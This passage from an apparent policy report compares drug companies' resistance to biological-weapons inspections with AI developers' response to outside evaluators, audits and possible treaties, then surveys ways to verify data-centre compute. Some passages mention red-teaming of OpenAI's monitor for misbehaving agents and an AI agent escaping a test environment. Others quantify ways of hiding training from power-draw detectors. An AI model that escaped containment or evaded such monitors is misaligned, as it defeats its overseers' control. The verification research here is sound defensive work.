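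Consultation probably made some difference too. The CMA's work group had advised negotiators for five years before governments finished the chemical treaty. In the biological talks, officials had met drug companies by spring 1998, and the Commerce Department had a group of industry advisers by 2000. But the letter of July 1998 went unanswered for six weeks, and the American delegation then formally presented the paper that the associations had asked it to withdraw. An industry source told Seachrist that this was "a major loss of trust in the administration".

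Earlier consultation might have avoided that quarrel, but drug companies would still have had no trade penalty to fear and no damaged reputation to repair. The CMA had also done much of the work itself, and an industry that expects to gain little from a treaty has less reason to make that effort. Drug companies' opposition may therefore partly explain their late and limited involvement.

### Trial visits to biological sites

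According to Rosenberg, other countries told the negotiators about 12 trial visits they had held. In all 12 reports, they concluded that visits not prompted by an accusation would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect confidential information. Half of the trials involved more than one country or included foreign observers, which made them more realistic than the chemical trials in which a country inspected only its own plants.

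The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the trials were run by American allies that already favoured visits, at sites that presumably had nothing to hide. Rosenberg does not mention any test like the espionage test at Luling, so the reports that no secrets escaped may mean only that nobody was looking for them.

The United States did not submit an official report on any trial, although the Pentagon carried out a trial visit to an American vaccine plant in October 1995. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told the House subcommittee that the visit had underlined the "unique challenges" of advanced biological technology that has both peaceful and military uses, but she gave no details.

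The 1999 law required more trials. By September 2000 the Pentagon was preparing one at a military site, while the Commerce Department was still looking for a private company to host another. It had nearly found one a few weeks earlier, but the plant was sold and the new owners were less willing. Majak admitted that the Commerce Department would probably not have results before the November round of negotiations.

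After the protocol failed, some drug industry experts took a more positive view of inspections. In a report by CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute, more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. They built on the work of earlier industry groups, which had disputed the common view that effective monitoring must expose trade or defence secrets. These experts did not necessarily speak for their companies, but their work shows that opinion within the industry was more varied than PhRMA's position suggested.

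### Who was responsible for the protocol's failure

Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave the American reasons for rejecting the text. Trade secrets were one of them, but he put more weight on the others:

- **Detection:** thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to biological weapons, so no list of declared sites could be complete. Most visits would also go to the countries least likely to cheat.
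- **Defence research:** the United States had the largest programme of protection against biological weapons, and declarations could expose sensitive parts of it.
- **Export controls:** some countries wanted the protocol to replace the controls of groups such as the Australia Group.
- **Ratification:** parts of the text conflicted with conditions that the United States had said it needed for Senate approval.

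Mahley's figure for American sites is consistent with Dando's estimate of tens per country, because Dando counted sites that governments would have to declare and Mahley counted sites that somebody could misuse. The gap between the two numbers was Mahley's main complaint about the text. His doubts about inspections have lasted. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes facility inspections and lists of dangerous germs as increasingly inadequate, though it attributes this to newer biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

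Reporters asked Mahley the same day whether lobbying by drug and biotechnology companies had led to the decision. He denied it and said that the cost to industry was only one component (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He would probably have denied it even if it were true, but other evidence supports him. The chairman's text already met most of the industry's demands. It kept confidential information out of declarations, ruled out sampling on ordinary visits, let the host country control access and exempted most drug plants from declaration. PhRMA still objected mainly to the visits themselves. If the visits had been the government's main concern too, it could have offered to accept the text without them. Instead, Mahley said that no changes would make the text acceptable.

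The government's position on trade secrets had also hardened. In written testimony from September 2000, which Rosenberg quotes, Mahley was confident that negotiators could protect confidential information as well as the chemical treaty did. Ten months later he called the safeguards insufficient. The chairman's text included random visits that the United States had opposed, so his earlier confidence may have depended on better terms. But Rosenberg suspected that officials had encouraged the industry's criticism and used it as cover for concerns of their own. By mid-2001 the industry's associations were avoiding any public position on the text.

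American officials were divided. Rosenberg blamed years of deadlock among mid-level officials under Clinton, who publicly supported the protocol but never gave firm instructions. Outside experts told the House subcommittee in June 2001 that internal conflicts had limited American influence on the talks, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). The chemical treaty was different because the elder George Bush had personally pushed for it as vice president and president.

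Disputes with other countries might have stopped the protocol even without the American rejection. In the final week, one delegation asked for every reference to confidential proprietary information to be deleted, arguing that the issue concerned only a few advanced countries. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan all had significant objections to the text, and any of them could have blocked a consensus. However, Rosenberg pointed out that none had rejected it outright. The European Union's members saw the protocol's faults but thought it would do more good than harm. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), a State Department release of Mahley's testimony, reported that James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told the House subcommittee that completing the protocol would serve American interests.

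The drug industry probably contributed to the protocol's failure but was not the main cause. Strong support from PhRMA would have removed one American objection but left those about detection, defence research and export controls. The Bush administration's internal review reportedly found 38 problems with the text. Publishing the list would show how many concerned companies.

The industry may have had more influence on the protocol's text. By September 2000 the American position matched PhRMA's on random visits, declarations and the green light rule, although officials also wanted the same limits for military reasons. Rosenberg argued that American demands had made the protocol much weaker than most Western governments wanted. The United States then gave that weakness as a reason for rejecting the protocol.

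## What AI companies have accepted and resisted from outside inspectors

American drug companies accepted voluntary visits under the biological weapons protocol but opposed the routine visits they could not refuse. Leading AI companies behaved much the same way in 2025 and 2026, although some now ask for laws that would take away their right to refuse.

These companies build "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nvidia designs most of the chips the models run on. A developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the methods it will use to train the next one. Any customer can question a released model, but outsiders who see unreleased models and internal research data could learn far more.

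### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days of work, compared with about 40 for a chemical inspection team of ten that stays for the full 96 hours.

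METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included figures on each stage of training, the computing power Anthropic used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

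METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of what might slow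 progress down.

Anthropic's reason is consistent with both fearing a dangerous race and wanting to stay ahead of its rivals. Either motive would give a company grounds for not helping rivals go faster. The two are hard to separate because the redactions would probably look the same.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also keeps inspection reports from the public, so secrecy alone does not make METR's assessment weaker than a chemical inspection. But OPCW inspectors can report a relevant fact even if the host government has marked it confidential, and their findings go to an organisation that answers to governments. Mowshowitz urged Congress to demand METR's full report, which suggests that Congress did not have it.

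### What the access revealed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

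The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

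This is fairly good evidence that outside access can reveal things a company's own reporting does not, since nobody outside Anthropic could have found the gap between the two versions from the public one. It is less clear whether METR's criticism prompted the change of position, because Anthropic may have been about to announce it anyway.

Anthropic had also given METR access again after METR criticized its earlier work. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and said that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" on the same subject (METR 2026). Anthropic would probably have looked for another reviewer if it had wanted only favorable reviews.

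### Access at other companies

Other developers have also given METR access. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic as companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments. The list includes no Chinese developers. According to METR's updates, two outside researchers, one of them from METR, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic that March.

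The terms favour the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval to publish.

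A company with something to hide could therefore decline to take part, withdraw from the review or remove the worst passage. METR would have said so in a serious case, and the embarrassment might deter a company that had already agreed to take part, but not one that never agreed. In October 2025 METR accepted that its review practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game them. It was discussing its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, for which Anthropic had supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

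The evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for the most sensitive projects. In 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The OPCW has had the same problem. A body that held the secrets of every leading AI company would be a much more attractive target.

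### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The administration's AI task force announced the auditor deadline after meeting the six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

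The accord commits more companies, including Nvidia and SpaceX, to outside scrutiny than any arrangement with METR has. But each company hires its own auditor, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, which is why governments regulate financial auditors. A chemical company can ask its government to reject an inspector, but it does not choose the inspector or pay the inspector's salary.

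Much will depend on details the standards have yet to settle, such as whether auditors can see unreleased models and whether anyone outside the company reads their findings. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Legal duties and the lobbying over them

Companies have been much less willing to accept outside checks that the law requires. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Two years later the same three companies signed an accord that includes outside audits. The most obvious difference from the bill is that nobody can fine them for breaking the accord.

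California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. It does not require them to admit auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed an agreement with the federal government or the European code described below. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

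Other companies tried to stop states from making such laws at all. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That March, OpenAI had asked the government for relief from state laws in return for voluntarily working with federal officials.

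Political donations split the same way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against state rules it considers excessive. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation is a reasonable clue to what OpenAI wanted, but not proof.

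The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to compulsory foreign inspection that American AI companies face, and they accept it in order to sell in Europe. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, and ask for access to the model or its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover on a company that refuses access. The article covers technical access to a model, not entry to an office or data centre.

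A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, though Google's Kent Walker complained at the time that requirements exposing trade secrets could harm European AI development. Chemical companies had also worried about exposing trade secrets. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta avoided the code's specific commitments by refusing, but it must still obey the act and remains subject to the European Commission's powers.

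### Nvidia and chip location checks

A government that checked the location of chips could learn, for example, that one sold to Malaysia was now in China, but not what anyone was computing on it. Nvidia's response to location checks is therefore a useful test of how a company treats a mild form of verification.

In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips for the Chinese market contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access. A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that built-in controls would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He wrote mainly about switches that could disable a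 chip remotely, which he distinguished from optional software that the customer controls.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including where the chips are located.

Nvidia had evidently found a technical way to do most of what the legislators wanted, but it objected to a check that customers could not turn off. Reber's security argument is somewhat persuasive against a remote switch, but much less so against software that reports a location. The commercial argument is simpler. Chinese buyers might well avoid a chip that reported to the US government. Optional software helps honest customers prove where their chips are, but a smuggler can leave it uninstalled.

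Nvidia's position resembles PhRMA's acceptance of "purely voluntary" visits. The CMA, by contrast, asked for wider compulsory coverage so that competitors would share the burden. A universal location requirement would not give Nvidia that benefit, because it would apply to American chips but not Chinese ones.

### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk responded favourably, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then set out principles for American legislation in November:

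- developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing;
- evaluators would work inside the companies;
- the government could block training that it considered too risky;
- a much stronger model could not help to build its successor until perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.

Evaluators who worked inside a company under a legal mandate would resemble treaty inspectors much more than METR does, and the company could not dismiss them after a bad review. But the plan is for a national law, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

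Altman and Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

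The lack of a checker is a serious problem because outsiders cannot measure the perplexity of an unreleased model. Without inspection, everyone would have to trust the developer's own score. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is also easy to game. If he is right, an inspector would need to see both the model's score and how the company trained it.

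The two companies have also asked for international rules. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei both told the UN Security Council that countries needed to cooperate on safety standards. Altman asked for prompt reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman considered no level of catastrophic risk acceptable. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead work on technical standards (Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026)). The day before they spoke, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

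ABC News also noted that both companies released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. The calls could still be sincere, since each company says it cannot slow the industry alone, but neither company had to give anything up to make them.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

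| Company | Access for METR | EU code of practice | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Signed | Did not sign |

All four companies accepted evaluators they could dismiss and an accord their own government wanted, but they differed on foreign commitments. Google signed the European code, which makes it easier to comply with binding law in a large market, but did not sign the Paris Call, which has no such benefit.

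### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve this. He repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), The Patriot Post asked who would benefit most from them.

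Amodei answered the first accusation in a statement later that October. He said that the California law Anthropic supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups because they are among its most important customers. This is a good answer for start-ups. Opponents of the chemical treaty had made the same accusation against large manufacturers, and it was weak for much the same reason.

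The reply does not deal with rivals of similar size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all developers equally may keep them in their current order, which suits the leader. But a government with the power to block dangerous training would probably use it first against the company with the strongest models, and inspectors would spend most of their time at that company.

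Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei, but Karpf wants regulation and doubts that the industry should write it, while Sacks wants less regulation. Neither objection shows that outside inspection would be useless, and an inspector independent of the companies would partly address Karpf's. Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge if it loses its lead. If it still supports the same rules then, it will be harder to accuse of wanting them for its own protection.

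### What the companies stand to lose

Frontier developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

At such rates even a short delay is expensive. If a 90-day wait pushed back all of a company's growth by 90 days, a company growing tenfold a year would have about 43 percent less revenue on any later date than it would have had without the wait, and one growing 3.5-fold would have about 27 percent less. The real loss would be smaller, because a company could keep selling its existing models during the wait. But a company that waited alone might also lose customers to competitors that did not.

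By contrast, admitting inspectors costs little. The highest estimate any witness gave the Senate for a chemical inspection was $500,000, and a large AI company could easily afford even ten such visits a year. AI companies have more to fear from the leak of a method or from the limit that inspectors would enforce. Chemical companies also risked leaks, but the treaty hardly limited their business because it banned a product they no longer made. A limit on frontier models would restrict the products from which AI companies expect to earn most of their money.

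Investors add to the pressure. Karpf reported that Anthropic, after two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing a stock offering in September and had talked of a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Investors who pay for such growth will not welcome a regulator who can stop a training run. But a listed company also has to disclose important risks, and the November filing shows that securities law can force a company to make a statement about AI safety that it might have preferred to word differently.

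Experience partly supports the companies' fear of rivals. In September an AI agent got out of a closed test environment at OpenAI. Constantin reported that OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Like the chemical associations in 1991, OpenAI wants rules that bind its competitors too. An American law could bind Google and Meta but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, so this argument supports an international agreement. Companies can also use the same argument to reject any rule that does not yet cover China.

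Chinese developers have said little that shows whether they would accept outside inspectors. They already submit public chatbots to their government for a security assessment, which mostly covers what the chatbots may say. Many also publish their model weights, so foreign researchers can test those models without permission, but they can't examine unreleased models or see how the companies train their models.

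Public distrust, by contrast, gives AI companies a reason to accept inspection. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described several layers of auditing and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, Open Magazine reported. Winzoski found a similar motive in chemical companies after Agent Orange. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development, so some of the distrust comes from inside the companies. A company might be able to satisfy the public with an auditor it chose itself, at least until something goes badly wrong.

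Access to markets could be a stronger inducement. Under an American export rule of September 2024, data centre operators abroad, including cloud companies that rent out computing power, can apply for standing permission to import advanced chips if they agree to on-site visits by American officials. Operators badly want that permission, which gives them a reason to admit foreign inspectors. The rule is closer to the chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members than anything AI developers have proposed, although a single government controls it. Cloud operators have published much less than model developers about what inspections they would accept.

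### Whether any company has endorsed international inspectors

OpenAI's leaders have come closest to supporting international inspections. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems and require audits. They wanted it to cover only systems far more powerful than those of the time and warned against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder reported. They did not discuss whether inspectors could enter OpenAI's offices or data centres, or what the inspectors could take away.

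Their proposal of November 2026 concerns more capable models and does not mention inspectors. OpenAI may still support an international authority, but it has not repeated the offer in its main public proposals this year, when accepting one would require it to give up far more than in 2023. Anthropic has gone further, both in practice, through its work with METR, and in what it would accept from the American government. Both companies have also let Britain's AI Security Institute, a foreign government body, test models before release, but only by invitation.

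No leading developer appears to have agreed to admit foreign or international inspectors to its premises on terms it could not later withdraw. Nor do Nvidia and the large cloud companies appear to have done so, apart from any that accept American visits abroad in exchange for chips. The CMA had formally supported the chemical treaty five years before governments finished it, and its members had opened working plants to trial inspections. AI companies have no draft treaty to endorse, so their silence is weaker evidence of opposition than a chemical company's silence would have been in 1990. Even without a treaty, they could offer a data centre for a trial inspection by a foreign team, as West Germany offered a chemical plant in 1989.

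## What inspectors of AI data centers could learn, and how secrets could be kept

In a trial inspection of an AI data centre, inspectors would see long rows of nearly identical cabinets. A chemical engineer can learn a lot about a plant from its pipes and gauges, but nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering a customer's question or training a new model. Traces of a chemical can also remain in a plant for weeks, whereas computation leaves nothing to sample, and a chip that trained a forbidden model last month may look exactly like one that did not. Inspectors would need measurements or records from when the chips were running, and these can contain a company's most valuable secrets.

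### What an inspector would have to establish

A limit on AI training would probably cap the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so the number of chips at a site and how long they have been running limit the size of any training run there. Inspectors could ignore sites too small to reach the cap. At larger sites, they would have to find out what the chips had been doing, because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference).

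Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into parts that amount to four questions:

- Did the work that the operator declared really take place as described?
- Did that work comply with the rule?
- Did the chips at known sites do anything else?
- Are there hidden sites, or large hidden stocks of chips?

Anyone trying to cheat would exploit the question that inspectors were worst at answering, so good answers to the other three would not help much. Visits to declared sites can do little to reveal hidden ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, expects intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centres are, which is plausible for a site with 100,000 chips. But a developer might split a training run among several smaller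 sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, though models of that size are small by current standards.

### What else inspectors could see or take

Some of a data centre's secrets are visible to anyone who walks through it, while others require access to its computers:

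- **Capacity and layout:** a visitor can see roughly how many chips the company has, how it cools them and how it connects them. A rival could use this to guess the size of the company's next model.
- **Training methods:** the code, the settings and the choice of data are in the company's files and its engineers' heads.
- **Customer data:** chips that run models for customers handle their questions and documents.
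- **Model weights:** these are on the same machines.

Even a sensor outside the chip could expose more than inspectors need to know. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that researchers have used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights and to reconstruct users' text.

### Copied weights and leaked know-how

A model's weights would be the worst single secret to lose. Someone who steals a chemical recipe still has to build a plant, buy raw materials and get the process to work. The Monsanto engineer at Luling came away with useful knowledge but not a product. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Adapting the model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it, according to Ansari. The owner cannot recall the copy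 or stop the thief from making more.

A model's weights can also be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each (an illustrative size) takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take less than three minutes.

The sums at stake are larger too. In the 1992 survey of corporate espionage, six thefts from chemical companies cost an average of about $14 million each, while Baker and colleagues describe large-scale AI development and deployment as billion-dollar undertakings. The comparison is rough because the cost of making a model differs from the loss if it is stolen, since the owner would still have the model and probably most of its customers.

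Training methods are closer than model weights to a chemical company's process know-how. An inspector could remember an unusual way of preparing training data, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights. The method might also stay valuable for longer, because developers replace their best models within months and a good method can improve several generations of models.

Weights and methods therefore need different precautions. A company could protect its weights by searching visitors for storage devices and keeping visitors off its network. To protect its methods, it has to limit what visitors see and read, as a chemical company does when it tapes over a gauge.

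### Copying without the weights

Fear of copying already strains relations between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only a large number of its answers, which it can collect as a customer.

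The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered the technique the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

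Inspections would hardly affect the distillation of released models, because anyone can already question those. But an evaluator who could ask an unreleased model enough questions might collect the answers needed to build an imitation, so a company would want to limit the number of questions and control where the answers went. If rivals work so hard to imitate a model, they would presumably value the original even more.

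Developers could also use distillation to get around a limit on training. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model above the limit, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that appears to comply. Inspectors who examined only the products on sale would miss the violation.

### How ready the proposed methods are

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, argues that the parties should agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else secret. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control AI chips, using published research and no new tests. The table gives the ratings for the methods most relevant to an inspection.

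| Method | What it could establish | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | How many chips a site has | Capacity and layout | Usable now |
| Register of chips | Where each chip went after sale | Who owns how many | Near-term |
| Power meter for the site | Whether heavy computing is going on | How busy the site is | Usable now for rough checks |
| Training records, checked by re-running samples | How a model was trained | Weights, data and code, if the checking facility leaks | Needs research |
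| Counters built into chips | How much computation each chip did | Anything else the counter can read | Needs research |

### Counting and sealing chips

Inspectors could compare the identifiers on a site's chips with a register that tracks each chip from the factory onwards. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a register is more practical than it would be for an ordinary commodity. Missile inspections under New START, an American-Russian treaty, offer a precedent for protecting secrets during a count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

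Between visits, seals could show whether anyone had opened a server or moved its chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that only show signs of tampering from those that react to it, for instance by destroying the secrets inside. The first kind would be faster to develop. Skilled people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but they would struggle to do this to a large share of a site's chips unnoticed.

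Cameras could help, though suitable ones are hard to buy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found that the tamper-proof cameras used in nuclear inspections were not on sale. It identified a commercial model that seemed suitable, but could not confirm that the camera stamped its pictures with the time and place.

Counting chips exposes little beyond the company's capacity, but it cannot show what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, which would avoid the problem that led American negotiators to narrow the chemical industry's proposal in 1991.

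### Measuring power

During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the cycle as its timing drifts. On simulated data, the detector recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

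An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest version of this method hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, the method also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 percent. These figures are encouraging, but the power readings did not come from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

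Inspectors can learn more from a sensor on each chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Training was hardest to detect when it was hidden within ordinary inference as brief updates to a small set of added weights. Their detector caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time at first, and at least 98 percent of the time after they added a rule that looked for the dip in power during each update. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so inspectors might accept a much slower sensor, which would probably reveal less about the model.

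In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the current a GPU draws during the declared work, then treat any other pattern as suspicious. On one H200 GPU, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, usually within about three seconds.

The initial recording is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors record it. When 90 seconds of training were added to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run. Its false alarms did not increase, so inspectors would have had no warning. False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. The working monitor raised one in 8.8 hours on a single chip, which would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. Inspectors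 could ignore alarms unless they occurred on many chips at once, though Kimpson did not test this.

These detectors look for training but do not measure how much computation took place. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data and the number format, and the operator controls both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy on an Nvidia A100 chip. The dishonest jobs hid extra work equal to 19 to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

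### Watching the network

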